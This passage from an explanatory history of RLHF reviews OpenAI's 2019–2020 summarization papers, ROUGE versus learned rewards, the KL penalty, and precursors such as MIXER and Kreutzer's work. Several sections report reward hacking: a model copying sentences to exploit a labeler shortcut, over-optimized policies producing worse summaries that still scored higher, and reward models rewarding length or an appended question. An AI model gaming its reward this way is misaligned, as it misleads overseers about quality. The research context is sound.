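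Summarization went less well. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model wrote summaries of Reddit posts that labelers preferred to human-written ones 96 percent of the time. But it copied 71 percent of its sentences directly from the posts, and 98 percent when it summarized news articles. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. By the researchers' own count, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries made only statements that the post supported, compared with 8 of 30 from a supervised model.

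Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues' simulation left out this kind of error, which labelers have in common. With people in place of ROUGE, a model could still exploit a flaw, but the flaw was now in the labeling process instead of the metric.

### Better labels and a larger model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked closely with their labelers, training them, answering their questions and monitoring their judgments. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 percent). Both OpenAI papers report agreement rates, although *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticizes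 this line of work for never evaluating the reliability of comparisons.

The final data set had 64,832 comparisons between two summaries of a Reddit post. The policy's reward was the reward model's score minus 0.05 times the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model. The larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, ended with a KL divergence of 14, so its penalty was 0.7 points. By the reward model's formula, people should prefer a summary with a 0.7-point lead about two times out of three.

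A model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the human-written summaries in 61 percent of comparisons, while a supervised model ten times as large did so in 43 percent. Length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's lead over supervised training, but the model still won about 65 percent of comparisons after a correction for length. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the training data, and nobody tested how well supervised training could have done if they had spent that time writing better summaries.

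### ROUGE against the learned reward

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the two kinds of reward directly. They generated $N$ summaries of a post with the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, selected the one that scored highest under either ROUGE or a reward model, and had people compare it with the human-written summary. This method, called best-of-$N$, needs no further training. A larger $N$ means stronger optimization, and they tested values up to 2,048.

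Human preference peaked at a smaller $N$ and a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and then fell faster. ROUGE did worse even though it scored every candidate against a human summary of the same post, which the reward models did not receive as input.

Agreement rates help to explain the result. The table shows how often each judge agreed with a labeler about which of two summaries by the same 6.7-billion-parameter model was better.

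| Summaries from | ROUGE | Reward model | Another labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Model trained on human feedback | 49.9% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

The better summaries were harder to rank, even for people. The reward model still ranked them about as well as another labeler, while ROUGE did no better than chance.

The learned reward could also be over-optimized. In a separate experiment with an earlier reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies with PPO and varied the KL penalty. Light optimization improved the summaries, but as the policies moved further from the supervised model, people's preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The final policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18, while a policy at 250 produced long, poor summaries full of oddities, though they still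 gave the rough gist of the post. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls such over-optimization common in language models.

Some of the reward models' flaws resembled those of the hand-made rewards. They gave higher scores to long summaries. About two thirds of the time, the smaller one also scored a human-written summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even for posts that did not ask for advice. Li and colleagues' dialogue model had likewise learned to end its replies with questions.

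### What stayed and what changed

The table compares MIXER with the 2020 summarization system.

| | MIXER | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Cross-entropy training on references | Pretraining, then cross-entropy training on references |
| Network | Recurrent, 128 to 512 units | Transformer, 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters |
| Reward for the whole output | BLEU or ROUGE-2 | Reward model trained on comparisons |
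| Reference needed for the reward | Yes | No |
| Algorithm | REINFORCE with a learned baseline | PPO with a critic |
| Restraint | Cross-entropy on the first part of each sentence, which shrinks over time | KL penalty throughout |

PPO is also a policy-gradient method. Here it used each batch of samples four times before drawing new ones. The critic was a separate network that started as a copy of the reward model.

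Because the reward did not require a reference summary, reinforcement learning could use posts with missing or poor human-written summaries. After filtering, Stiennon and colleagues had 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning, but only 123,169 with summaries good enough for supervised training.

### How much RLHF owes to the earlier work

The two OpenAI papers cite much of the earlier literature but take few of their methods from it. Ziegler and colleagues list work by Ranzato and Paulus, along with Google's translation system, as examples of reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. The clearest direct borrowing is the KL penalty, which they credit to Jaques's work on melodies and dialogue. The idea of asking people to choose between outputs came from research by Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017) in simulated environments.

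Later papers also cited the early work as a warning about optimizing automatic metrics. Ziegler and colleagues quote Paulus's conclusion that optimizing ROUGE alone can harm quality, and use it to argue that reinforcement learning on language needs human data. Stiennon and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that higher ROUGE scores do not reliably mean better summaries.

The translation researchers came closer to RLHF than these citations suggest. By 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues had combined supervised pretraining, a reward model trained on human judgments and a policy gradient. They had also tried training the reward model on comparisons, using Christiano's formula. Ziegler and colleagues differed mainly in their large pretrained model and the number of judgments they used. They cite the Kreutzer study as one of several experiments that used human evaluations as rewards, not as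 the basis of their method. Citations show only what researchers acknowledged, but they suggest that RLHF combined two lines of research rather than developing from MIXER alone.

### Exposure bias becomes a minor argument

Exposure bias was one of the two reasons for MIXER, and Kreutzer and colleagues still named it in 2017. The main reason for reinforcement learning in the OpenAI papers is that neither references nor metrics capture what people want. Ziegler and colleagues mention only in their conclusion that supervised training cannot correct mistakes that arise when a model samples its own text. Stiennon and colleagues list three weaknesses of supervised training: it treats important and trivial errors alike, it teaches the model to imitate bad examples as well as good ones, and it creates a mismatch between training and sampling. They expect the mismatch to matter more for long texts.

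*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) later trained the language model on human preferences without a separate reinforcement learning stage or any sampling during training. It matched or beat PPO-based RLHF on summarization and single-turn dialogue. The preferences are still about text that language models wrote, so training is not limited to human-written prefixes. But the result shows that a model can learn from human preferences without continually training on its own latest outputs, the original remedy for exposure bias.
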